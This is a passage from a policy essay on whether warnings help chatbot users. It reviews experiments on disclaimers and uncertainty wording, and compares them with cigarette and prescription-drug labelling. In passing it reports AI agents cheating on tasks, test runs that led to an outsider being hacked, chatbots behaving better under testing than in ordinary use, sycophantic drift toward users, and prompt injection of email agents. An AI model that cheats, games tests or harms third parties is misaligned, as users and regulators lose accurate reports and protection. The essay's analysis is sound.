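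OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning. No outsider could have counted those conversations, and a rule that forced OpenAI to publish every such count might have discouraged it from making one. States may also respond to bad news by opposing the testing itself. After the Hugging Face incident, the Iowa Attorney General and 14 others demanded that OpenAI stop all the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. They had good reason, since the tests had harmed an outsider, but a company might respond by running fewer tests or saying less about them.

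Polinsky and Shavell agree that consumers are better off if a company has to share what it already knows. They object to requiring disclosure of information that a company can choose not to gather. One reply is that a legislature can remove that choice by requiring companies to run particular tests and publish the results. Failure-to-warn law also discourages deliberate ignorance by holding companies to what reasonable testing would have shown, although an injured user may struggle to prove what that testing would have found.

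AI companies also have other reasons to test. They need to find failures to improve the next model, and business customers ask for test results. Outside testers such as Gray Swan will measure some failures whether or not the companies do. These pressures are weaker for harms like emotional dependence, which take weeks to develop and show up mainly in conversations that only the company can study.

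Polinsky and Shavell also find that the conflict disappears if a company must pay for all the harm its product causes, whether or not it was careless. Because the company would bear the risk, customers would pay $100 for the chatbot whatever the test found, and the company would gain nothing by hiding the result. This works only if people can prove the harm and recover the full cost. For chatbots, it would also require courts to treat false answers as product defects, which is hard to reconcile with the mushroom case.

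## The case against relying on warnings, and what experiments show

The fourth view is that warnings mostly don't help users, because a notice telling people to check an answer gives them work they hoped to avoid and may be unable to do. The first three positions disagree about what makes a company warn its users, but they all assume that warnings do some good. On the fourth view, the company should make errors rarer, build checks into the product and report faults to experts who can act on them, because it has the test results, the engineers and the power to change the product.

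Safety engineers have long ranked remedies in this order: remove the hazard, guard against it, and warn people only about what remains. Blanchard and colleagues give two examples of fixes a company can make before a user sees a chatbot's answer. It can have the chatbot draw its answers from a verified set of documents, or have a person review some of them. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) similarly advises organizations that provide chatbots to customers or staff to log the answers, provide a route to a human for serious questions, and narrow what the chatbot handles if they can't tell whether anybody checks its answers.

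Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave AI models medical questions containing made-up terms, and the models often elaborated on them with confidence. Adding one line to the prompt, cautioning the model that the question might contain inaccurate information, cut the hallucinations dramatically, according to HIT Consultant (2025). This result makes warnings appealing, but the researchers were warning the model, and the fourth position depends on whether warnings also work on people.

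### From the notice to the decision

Suppose an airline's chatbot gives a passenger the wrong deadline for claiming a refund. For "Check important info" to save her money, she has to notice the line, understand that it applies to this answer, doubt the answer, check it well enough to find the error, and then act on what she found. If four passengers in five got through each of these five steps, only a third would reach the end. (The numbers are invented.)

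Blanchard and colleagues group the later steps into skepticism, verification and reliance, and point out that people can complete one step without the next. In the 18 studies they list, researchers nearly always measured reliance, meaning whether the AI's answer affected people's decisions. They seldom measured skepticism directly, so a trial that finds no effect usually can't show which step failed. In one of the exceptions, Liu and colleagues (2026) logged what 77 people did while using a chatbot set up to give plausible false information. Some of the people who relied on it most hesitated over a false statement but accepted it anyway.

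### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

Two teams have tested the actual warning shown under ChatGPT's text box. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After each student chose one, a message attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Half of the students also saw the warning, displayed prominently. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

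The title of that paper is a little too strong. These students were already giving ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people give advice in similar experiments, so there was little overreliance for the warning to reduce. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so a student who switched wasn't necessarily making a mistake. And the result is too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved the odds of switching, or that it doubled them. The warning may have made students think harder, since 60% of warned students who kept their diagnosis explained why they disagreed, compared with 51% in the other group, but this could be chance.

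Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the same ChatGPT line on people with less reason to be wary. In two experiments with 1,223 Americans, most participants read a misleading article in favor of trickle-down economics, then rated statements about the subject. Showing them the line after the article changed neither their trust in AI nor the article's influence on them. A 174-word passage explaining why AI makes things up lowered their trust, but the article still influenced them about as much.

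Telling people about the error itself did work. In the second experiment, a 77-word note said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and summarized the criticisms of the theory. It reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations, a modest effect. Readers returned to roughly the same views as people who had never seen the arguments only when they got both the note and a general passage about AI. Spearing and colleagues suspect that the general passage failed alone because readers distrusted the article but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with it. Chatbot users, too, often know too little about a subject to see what is wrong with an answer they distrust.

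A third experiment gives more support to general warnings. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions from a law school entrance test and guess the number of beans in a jar. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. For some participants, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information". On the logic questions, the reminder cut the share who followed wrong advice from 56% to 44%, while the share who followed good advice went from 66% to 71%.

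This is the best result for a general warning, but it may be luck. Bo and colleagues made twelve comparisons of how well people told good advice from bad, and this was the only one to reach statistical significance. The reminder didn't reliably help with the jars or significantly raise the share of correct answers on either task.

These findings explain why companies readily post general warnings. A notice that hardly changes what people do is also unlikely to make them switch to a competitor, and such a notice helped OpenAI in court. Advertising can also undo what little doubt the notice creates. Blanchard and colleagues observe that the organization posting a disclaimer is usually also promoting the product as reliable.

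### Doubt expressed in the answer

A chatbot can also express doubt in the answer itself, which people are already reading. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong, and could search the web. For two groups, half of the answers opened with a phrase of doubt.

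| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 88.5% | 33.0% | 3.25 |
| "I'm not sure, but…" on half of them | 90.2% | 47.8% | 2.91 |
| "There is uncertainty, but…" on half of them | 88.7% | 40.1% | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% | |

Adding "I'm not sure, but…" to an AI's answers raised users' overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, even though researchers added the phrase at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. A company that added it to the model's weakest answers might raise accuracy further. But on questions the AI got wrong, people who saw the phrase still did worse than people who had no AI.

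The last column matters most for a company's motive, because it shows that the phrase that helped users most also made them less willing to use the system. "There is uncertainty, but…" did not make them less willing, but its benefit was smaller and statistically uncertain. A company that chose between the two by asking users which chatbot they preferred would pick the less effective warning. The researchers, who worked for an American technology company, advised regulators against blanket rules on expressing uncertainty until there is more evidence.

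A chatbot's wording can greatly increase or reduce how much people rely on its answers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on an answer after different openings. People relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". Only about 25 people judged each phrase, so the exact figures are imprecise, but the range is very large. A company can make people rely more on its chatbot just by training it to sound sure.

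Numerical expressions of uncertainty have done worse than verbal ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people hard medical questions along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty scores, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word. None of the scores improved accuracy. Participants were right 65.7% of the time without scores and 61.7% to 64.8% of the time with them.

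People seem to have relied on the scores for each step instead of checking the answers. Those who saw them opened a linked source on 32% of questions, versus 56% for people who saw no scores, and searched the web less. Checking less would be reasonable if the scores were accurate, but language models often report high confidence in wrong answers. Scores for each word made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Users in this trial did not benefit from a display like this, but it could still suit a company because it looks candid and gives people less reason to leave the app.

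### Whether people check, and whether checking works

Linking to sources makes checking easier. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered eight hard factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. The researchers asked people not to run their own searches, and varied whether the AI's answer came with an explanation, links to real sources, or both.

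| The answer came with | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | How well the wrong answer seemed justified (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.81 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 3.90 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.44 |

Sources alone reduced users' agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and increased their agreement with right ones. Users also rated answers with sources more highly than bare answers, so the company's interests and its users' interests partly align. Users liked explanations even more, so a company that followed their ratings would supply both. But when answers had both, users agreed with wrong ones almost as often as when they had neither.

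Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened one got the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links and ignored them. Checking may have helped, or more careful people may have checked more often.

Training doesn't solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For some of them, the researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. Those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than colleagues who got error-free suggestions. Because all of them had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it didn't fully protect them. A seven-word notice is unlikely to do better than the course.

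Students may be more vulnerable. In a trial with 111 novice medical students, misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*).

Lawyers have unusually strong reasons to check AI output, since courts have punished several for filing invented citations. Yet a public database that Blanchard and colleagues cite had recorded 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. Knowing the danger and facing a penalty are therefore sometimes not enough to make lawyers check, though the count doesn't show how often they fail to, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI.

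### Repeated notices

People stop noticing a warning they see all the time, which psychologists call habituation. This is partly a sensible response. If a chatbot is wrong once in 20 answers, a user who follows the warning and checks every answer will find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20, and will soon decide that checking is a waste of time. If the error rate falls to one in 200, 199 checks in 200 will find nothing. As the chatbot improves, users therefore become more likely to ignore a constant warning and to miss the errors that remain.

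The trials can't show whether warnings lose their effect with repetition, because participants saw only a handful of answers in one sitting, whereas a daily ChatGPT user may see the footer thousands of times a year. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of their reminder may fade with repeated exposure, and suspect that such notices work best for new users or for tools that people open only occasionally. They suggest varying the warning within the conversation, or showing it only where errors are most likely.

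A company would also lose fewer customers by following the second suggestion than by showing a permanent notice, as in the earlier tax example. But it has to find out which questions are risky and then admit that they are.

### Specific warnings

The strongest argument for specific warnings is that general doubt makes users reject good answers too. Bo and colleagues also tried highlighting the words the model was least sure of. On the logic questions, highlighting cut the share of people who followed wrong advice from 56% to 38%. But the share who followed good advice also fell, from 66% to 52%, although that drop may be due to chance.

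Half of the advice in the experiment was wrong, so this was a good trade. Everyday chatbot answers are wrong much less often. The next table applies the two effects, 18 and 14 points, to 100 answers at different error rates. It assumes that the effects stay the same and that the user starts with a different answer in mind.

| Wrong answers per 100 | Wrong answers that users newly reject | Right answers that users newly reject | Right answers lost for each error avoided |
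|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 7 | 0.8 |
| 12.5 | 2.3 | 12.3 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 13.3 | 15 |

If 5 answers in 100 are wrong, a warning that makes users doubt all of them does more good than harm only if following a wrong answer is about 15 times as harmful as ignoring a right one. That may be true of medicines, but hardly of film trivia. If the company limits the warning to a subject where one answer in eight is wrong, as in the invented notice about flight refunds, following a wrong answer need only be about five times as harmful.

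Very few researchers have tested such warnings. Blanchard and colleagues single out an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), who gave people descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail. The descriptions helped people find errors and rely on the AI when they should, in all three areas tested. But the 225 participants were using systems that classify things, such as fake reviews and photographs of birds, and these systems have far fewer weak spots to describe than a chatbot does.

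Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people were better at judging a language model's accuracy when its explanations matched its actual confidence. According to other research that Blanchard and colleagues review, hallucinations tend to cluster near the limits of a model's knowledge. This clustering makes them easier to warn about.

This evidence is promising but limited, because none of the studies in the review compared how people treat a risky subject and a safe one in the same experiment. They therefore don't show that a warning like "often wrong about refunds" makes people check answers about refunds and leave the rest alone. It might just as easily make them trust everything else too much. A company can't yet be confident that a specific warning would prevent enough failures to make up for the customers it might lose, so it has a respectable reason to wait.

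### What people do after learning about hallucinations

Companies may fear that frank warnings would destroy trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 German-speaking adults online, 187 of whom used chatbots. Most of the questions were open. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% said it hadn't changed, 20% that it had fallen slightly and 31% that it had fallen a lot.

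People who trusted the chatbot less didn't necessarily use it less. Some went back to search engines, but others kept using it more cautiously. One became suspicious but said, "I still don't use ChatGPT any less." Many trusted the chatbot with small matters and checked its answers on important ones, which is roughly what a good warning should achieve.

The survey can't show how customers would react to a warning. Ryser and colleagues recruited people through their university, LinkedIn and email, and 82% of respondents already knew about hallucinations. They surveyed people only once and relied on self-reports. Relying on self-reports is risky because 38% of respondents claimed to check every answer, while a much larger survey they cite, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, found that 66% of employees used AI output without checking it.

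Some respondents who hadn't known about hallucinations seem to have lost trust during the survey itself, when they saw an example of one. One of them, who had been using ChatGPT to summarize texts and now wondered about giving it up, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust." The concrete example apparently lowered their trust when the footer hadn't, and a company could take this as a reason to keep the footer vague.

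### Small effects on many people

A defender of warnings can reply that a weak effect is still worth having when a product has a billion users. Suppose each of them gets one false answer a year that would cost them $100, and a notice leads one person in a thousand to catch it. The notice would save a million people $100 million a year and cost almost nothing. (These figures are invented.)

None of the trials could have detected an effect that small. By a standard calculation, detecting a change from 15.0% to 15.1% in how often people act on an answer would take about two million people in each group. University researchers can't recruit that many people, but OpenAI could run the trial on a fraction of ChatGPT's users. The two trials of ChatGPT's own warning tested about the weakest warning a company could write, so their results are much weaker evidence against warnings in general than against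 that one.

This is a good reason to keep the footer, but not to settle for its current wording, because a company that can show a sentence to a billion people could show them a more useful one. The company has little reason to look for one, though, because the $100 million in the example goes to users.

### What fixing the product leaves undone

Better models don't automatically lead to better decisions. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. The AI models, including GPT-4o, identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using whatever they would normally use at home. These models are now old, but the problem arose in the interaction between person and model, not from gaps in the models'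 medical knowledge, so a company could miss it by testing only the model.

The fourth position is also convenient for companies. "Users ignore warnings" is a reason to spend money on repairs, but companies can equally use it to justify saying nothing while the repairs are unfinished. A company that takes the argument seriously would have to show that it had made the repair, or at least told somebody who could press for one. It can also both repair the product and warn users, since the test that reveals a weakness in refund rules can help engineers fix it and help the company word a notice.

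Companies cannot prevent some failures without the user's help, however good the product becomes. To guard against prompt injection, a user can decide once, at the start, not to give an email agent access to a bank account. Checking facts takes a new decision with every answer, so the poor results for hallucination warnings may not apply to warnings about prompt injection.

The trials provide even less evidence about persona instability. Their participants answered set questions in short sessions, mostly about facts, and none spent weeks confiding in a chatbot that increasingly agreed with them. A person in that position may be the last to doubt the chatbot, which is a reason to fix the product rather than rely on warnings. But none of the trials tested whether a warning could help a parent or friend step in.

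## Tobacco: warnings that informed smokers and shielded companies

Most trials of chatbot warnings lasted a single sitting, but American cigarette packs have carried a health warning since 1966. Before then, some cigarette companies won customers by playing on smokers' health fears, even though their own products were just as suspect. This history bears on two disputes about AI: whether rivals will expose a danger that all their products share, and whether a compulsory warning protects the customer or the company.

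### Advertising on fear

In *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (1986), the economist Calfee argued that smokers once learned more about the dangers of smoking from competition between cigarette companies than from regulators. For decades, companies had advertised that their brands caused fewer coughs and sore throats. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, believed that all the big brands were equally harmless, so it considered any claim that one was less harmful than another to be false. In 1950 it began ordering companies to stop making these claims. But the orders covered only existing brands, and that same year two large studies linked smoking to lung cancer.

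Lorillard, which had 6% of the market, launched a filter cigarette called Kent in 1952 and promised "the greatest health protection in cigarette history". Philip Morris claimed that its brand "takes the fear out of smoking". All four of the smaller manufacturers advertised this way, but R. J. Reynolds and American Tobacco, which together had 59% of the market, never did.

A hypothetical example shows why a company's size mattered. Suppose an advertisement shrinks a $100 million market by 4% but raises the advertiser's share by one percentage point. A company that started with 6% ends up with 7% of $96 million, or $6.72 million, which is 12% more than before. A company that started with 30% ends up with 31% of $96 million, or $29.76 million, which is $240,000 less than before. A company gains if it started with less than 24% of the market.

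Cigarette sales per person had risen almost every year since 1931, but fell 3% in 1953 and another 6% in 1954. Calfee points out that sales had not fallen as sharply since, even after the Surgeon General's report of 1964, compulsory warnings and the end of television advertising. Brown & Williamson, a small company that concentrated on filters, was the only manufacturer whose sales rose in 1954.

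In the fall of 1954, the FTC circulated draft advertising guides for the whole industry. They prohibited any mention of throats, lungs or doctors but allowed companies to advertise taste and pleasure. By the time the FTC issued the guides in 1955, the advertisements already complied, and sales recovered that year.

This episode is a counterexample to the "curse of debiasing". Hilton's guests could avoid the extra charges without changing hotels, but a frightened smoker had to quit or switch brands, and the filter brands offered an alternative.

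### The tar derby

Cigarette companies began competing over health again in 1957, when experts started to argue that cigarettes with less tar, the sticky residue in smoke, would cause less cancer. Reader's Digest and Consumer Reports published measurements showing that most filter cigarettes gave off about as much tar as unfiltered ones. The smaller companies then competed to advertise the lowest figures. Average tar and nicotine levels, which had hardly changed in thirty years, fell by nearly 40% between mid-1957 and the end of 1959.

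In December 1959, the FTC began secret talks with the six manufacturers, and early in 1960 it announced a "voluntary" ban on tar and nicotine claims. Reader's Digest tested cigarettes in 1961 and 1963 and found no significant improvement. When the FTC allowed tar and nicotine figures in advertisements again in 1966, the industry's advertising body objected. Two of the smaller companies soon left that body, and the figures returned to advertisements.

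Gray Swan's tracker could do for AI agents what Reader's Digest did for cigarettes, because a company whose agents have a low cheating rate can quote a rate that it didn't produce itself.

### What is disputed in Calfee's account

The advertisements may not have caused the fall in sales. Newspapers and magazines were reporting the cancer studies at the same time, and an experiment in which cigarette tar gave mice skin cancer made headlines in late 1953. Calfee's best evidence that the advertisements did reduce sales is that sales grew in the later 1950s, when the cancer reports were more convincing but companies could no longer appeal to fear in their advertisements. But by then smokers could switch to filter cigarettes instead of quitting, and the companies were jointly reassuring them, so sales might have recovered regardless of what the FTC did.

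The advertisements were also poor sources of information. In them, companies reminded smokers that cigarettes might be dangerous, then claimed that one brand had solved the problem. Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, found no reliable answers about tar in the "hazy, happy, healthy world of cigarette advertising". Kent's first filter contained asbestos, and by 1955 Kent gave off six times as much tar as in 1952 because companies had weakened their filters to improve the flavor.

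The benefits of the tar derby are also in doubt. Calfee cites research that found that lung cancer deaths fell roughly in proportion to tar levels. But in 2001 the US National Cancer Institute concluded that half a century of changes in cigarette design had not benefited public health. Smokers drew harder on low-tar cigarettes, or covered the tiny air holes that lowered the readings on smoking machines, so competition had improved the test results without making cigarettes safer for smokers.

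AI companies could repeat this mistake. If a chatbot behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, companies could compete to publish the lowest failure rate while users saw little improvement.

### The companies' joint response

On December 15, 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss studies linking smoking to cancer. PBS's *A Council of War* quotes a memo that Hill & Knowlton, their public relations firm, wrote the following week about "a serious problem of public relations". The companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which would insist that nobody had proved smoking caused disease. Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

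In January 1954, the companies placed an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million people. Frontline's *A Frank Statement* reproduces the text, which acknowledged the experiments on mice but said they were "not regarded as conclusive in the field of cancer research". The companies assured smokers that cigarettes were safe and promised to support impartial research. In 2006, a federal judge found that they had instead conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers.

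The dates complicate Calfee's claim that regulators silenced the companies, because most of the industry had agreed at the Plaza Hotel meeting to reassure the public, about nine months before the FTC circulated its draft guides. FEE, an American free-market group, uses Calfee's history against the law professor Einer Elhauge, who argues that markets need antitrust law to stop companies from colluding on quality as well as prices. The Plaza Hotel meeting gives Elhauge's argument some support.

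But the agreement did not end fear advertising. Lorillard was still promising health protection in 1954, and companies kept running such ads whenever the FTC let them. The companies easily agreed on what to tell the public about smoking in general, but they found it much harder to give up advertising that took customers from one another, and did so only when the FTC made them.

### The label of 1965

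The Surgeon General's report of January 1964 concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. That summer, the FTC adopted a rule requiring packs and advertisements to disclose that smoking is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases. The law firm Collier Shannon Scott traces the first wave of federal tobacco laws to this rule. Before the FTC could enforce the rule, Congress passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act in 1965 and chose much milder wording: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health."

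Congress left death and cancer out of the warning and required it only on packs. The act also barred the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until mid-1969. States and cities could not add a stronger statement to the pack. *The Role of the Media*, a National Cancer Institute monograph, lists this restriction among the main legal limits on tobacco regulation. So the companies got one mild label for the whole country and a defense against any later smoker who claimed not to know the risk. Cigarette sales per person fell 3.5% in 1964 but rose again in 1965 and 1966.

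The next tobacco law also benefited the companies. From 1967, television and radio stations that ran cigarette commercials had to give airtime to anti-smoking messages. Congress banned the commercials from January 2, 1971, and most of the anti-smoking messages went off the air with them. In *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned*, Doron calls this one of the neater examples of an industry using regulation for its own purposes.

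### *Cipollone v. Liggett*

In the same law, Congress slightly strengthened the label and widened the protection it gave companies. States could no longer impose any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of properly labeled cigarettes. In 1992, the Supreme Court had to decide whether those words also stopped smokers from suing.

Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942, at 16, and died of lung cancer in 1984. For most of that time she smoked brands made by Liggett, which had advertised its L&M filter as "just what the doctor ordered". In 1988, a jury found that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966, but it held Cipollone 80% responsible for her illness, so her husband recovered nothing on that claim. But the jury awarded him $400,000 because Liggett had broken promises in its early advertisements. An appeals court overturned the award,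 and the case went to the Supreme Court.

The justices ruled that the 1965 act did not block lawsuits for damages, but that the later law blocked some of them.

| A smoker's claim | Result in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Advertisements after 1969 should have carried more or clearer warnings | Blocked |
| Advertisements after 1969 played down the warning on the pack | Blocked |
| The company broke an explicit promise about its cigarettes | Allowed |
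| The company lied about an important fact | Allowed |
| Companies conspired to deceive smokers | Allowed |

Congress's label therefore protected companies from claims that they had told smokers too little, but not from claims over false statements. Three of the nine justices would have let all the claims go ahead, and two would have blocked all of them. Cipollone's family dropped the suit later that year because it had become too expensive, and they never received any money.

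Other plaintiffs later benefited from the surviving claims. In 1998 the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years to settle suits over the cost of treating smokers. Those suits relied heavily on allegations of deception. In 2008 the Supreme Court let smokers sue under a state consumer law over the word "light" on packs.

### Whether the warnings work

Researchers have tested cigarette warnings far more thoroughly than chatbot warnings. *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial with 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina. The smokers brought their cigarettes to weekly visits, where staff stuck warnings on the packs. Half got pictures of the harms with new text, covering the top half of the front and back. The others got the existing text warnings on the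 side.

Over four weeks, 40% of the smokers given picture labels tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% of those given text labels. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for a week. The labels also differed in size, position and wording, so the trial can't show how much of the difference was due to the pictures. Smokers reported their own behavior, and people often relapse after a week without cigarettes. Even so, no trial of ChatGPT's footer has found a change in behavior as large as the six-point difference in attempts to quit.

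The pictures did not make smokers think harm was more likely. Noar, Rohde and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in a meta-analysis of 57 studies with 42,854 participants, *Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Some Risk Appraisals but Not Risk Beliefs*. Compared with text, pictures made people think much more about the risks of smoking (by 1.27 standard deviations) but did not change their beliefs about those risks. Most smokers already know that smoking is dangerous, and a picture on the pack reminds them as they reach for a cigarette.

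A longer trial had less encouraging results. For three months, Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions*, sold cigarettes to 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit at the start. Some got packs with Australian pictures of gangrene and throat cancer. The pictures made cigarettes seem less enjoyable and made smokers think more about quitting, but by the end 5.5% of the smokers given these packs had quit for a month, compared with 4.7% of those given ordinary packs. So few people quit that the trial could have missed an effect as large as the one Brewer and colleagues found.

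Evidence from whole countries generally supports stronger warnings. An earlier review led by Noar found that in six of nine studies, smoking became less common after places strengthened their warnings. UNC Lineberger, a cancer center at the University of North Carolina, puts the average relative fall at 13%. Governments often raise taxes or restrict smoking in the same years, so the warnings may not account for the whole decline. Stanford law professor Rabin (2008) attributes the decline in American smoking mainly to public information, smoke-free laws and taxes, and less to lawsuits and limits on advertising.

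Two findings favor specific warnings. In the countries Noar reviewed, knowledge of the health effects rose by 10% on average, but by 32% where the warnings had new content. UNC Hussman's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* summarizes a meta-analysis of 24 e-cigarette studies, which found that warnings about particular health harms generally worked better than warnings about addiction.

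### The pictures American packs still lack

In 2009, Congress wrote nine new warnings into law and told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to add color pictures. As of December 2026, American cigarette packs still carried the text warnings introduced in 1985. Califf, a former head of the FDA, writes in *Smoke and Mirrors* (2026) that 140 countries require pictures.

Tobacco companies have kept the pictures off packs by suing. A federal appeals court threw out the FDA's first rule in 2012, on free-speech grounds, because the agency had not shown that the pictures would reduce smoking. The FDA tried again in 2020, this time aiming to improve public understanding of the harms. It kept only two of Congress's nine statements and wrote nine of its own, several about less familiar harms such as diabetes and blindness. The Fifth Circuit, another appeals court, ruled in 2024 that this version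 did not violate the companies' right to free speech.

The companies then argued that the FDA had exceeded its powers. On August 18, 2026, in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company versus Food & Drug Administration* (Willett, 2026), the same court upheld an order delaying the rule because Congress had listed nine warnings and the FDA wanted eleven. A court in Georgia had already struck down the whole rule in 2025 because the FDA had not disclosed important data when it asked for public comments. The FDA could win its appeal in the Georgia case and still be unable to enforce the rule while the Texas delay lasts.

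The FDA's change of aim may have helped it in the free-speech case, but it doesn't fit the research well. Pictures seem to change what smokers do more than what they believe, yet the FDA could no longer justify the warnings mainly by arguing that they help people quit. Califf notes that the rule contains no estimate of how many lives it would save, although it estimates the industry's costs at $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion over ten years.

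### How far the comparison holds for chatbots

Cigarette companies exposed a danger common to all their products, so AI companies might too. A small company with a better test result to advertise is the most likely to do so, since it has the most customers to win and would lose the least business if some people gave up chatbots altogether. But it would probably present its own model as the solution. Customers would hear that other chatbots invent facts, and might trust the advertiser's chatbot more than they should.

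The 1965 cigarette label is a closer comparison. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is as mild and general as "may be hazardous to your health", and it has already helped OpenAI in court. But OpenAI wrote its own notice, so judges can find it inadequate, whereas an act of Congress stopped smokers from arguing in court that cigarette companies should have given stronger warnings. AI companies would get similar protection if Congress prescribed a mild chatbot notice and barred states from requiring a stronger one. The tobacco cases suggest that companies could still be sued over false claims in their advertising, which is much of what Florida and eight other states allege against OpenAI.

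The trial results carry over less well to chatbots. Cigarettes harm people who use them exactly as intended and have few benefits, so a warning succeeds if it puts people off smoking, and a disgusting picture can do that without teaching them anything. But most chatbot answers are useful, so a chatbot warning has to help people tell risky answers from safe ones.

Smokers also want something different from a warning than most chatbot users do. Many smokers already hope to quit, and the picture on the pack prompts them at the right moment. Someone asking a chatbot about a refund wants the right answer and doesn't want to stop using the chatbot. The closest equivalent to a smoker may be someone who depends on a chatbot for company and would like to use it less. A reminder during the conversation might help that person as the pictures help smokers, but a trial of cigarette packs can't show whether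 it would.

Cigarettes also change slowly. The text warnings of 1985 are stale but still true, and Congress's nine statements remain accurate after a 17-year delay. If Congress had mandated the wording of a specific warning for Claude Fable 5, the warning could have been wrong about Fable 5.2, which came out within six months, before a court would have heard the first challenge.

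## Prescription drugs: specific warnings kept current by a regulator

Congress wrote the cigarette warnings and has seldom revised them. For prescription drugs, it delegated oversight of warnings to the FDA, which agrees on each label with the manufacturer and can revisit it when new risks appear. A drug label lists the harm, the patients most at risk and often how frequently the harm occurs. ChatGPT's footer gives users none of this information. Drugs are therefore a good test of whether an outside authority can make warnings specific and keep them current. They also provide the best evidence of what happens when a warning frightens people too much.

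### How a drug gets its label

Since 1938, American drug makers have needed the FDA's review before selling a new drug. At first, the agency had to prove harm to keep a drug off the market. In 1962, Congress instead made the company prove that its drug is safe and effective for the uses on the label. The company usually tests the drug on a few healthy volunteers, then on a small group of patients, and finally on hundreds or thousands of patients. In these last trials, it compares patients taking the drug with others taking a placebo or an older treatment. Many of the label's figures come from these trials.

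Even large trials miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule. Likewise, suppose a company asks its chatbot 3,000 realistic medical questions and gets no dangerous answers. If users ask the chatbot a million such questions a day, the company could not rule out a thousand dangerous answers a day.

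The FDA sorts the risks on a label into grades:

- A boxed warning covers risks that may lead to death or serious injury.
- Contraindications are situations in which nobody should use the drug, because the risk clearly outweighs any benefit.
- Warnings and precautions cover other significant hazards and what to do about them.
- Adverse reactions are the remaining side effects that the drug probably causes.

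This ranking is meant to "prevent overwarning", so that minor risks don't hide serious ones. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a company may list only known hazards as contraindications, and if there are none it must write "None". It must add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes a significant hazard, without waiting for proof.

Drug labels are long, so the FDA added a summary called Highlights at the top, as the Federal Register's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) describes. A boxed warning in Highlights can take up no more than 20 lines. The company also has to date the label, list major changes for at least a year and tell readers where to report side effects.

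### Changes after sale

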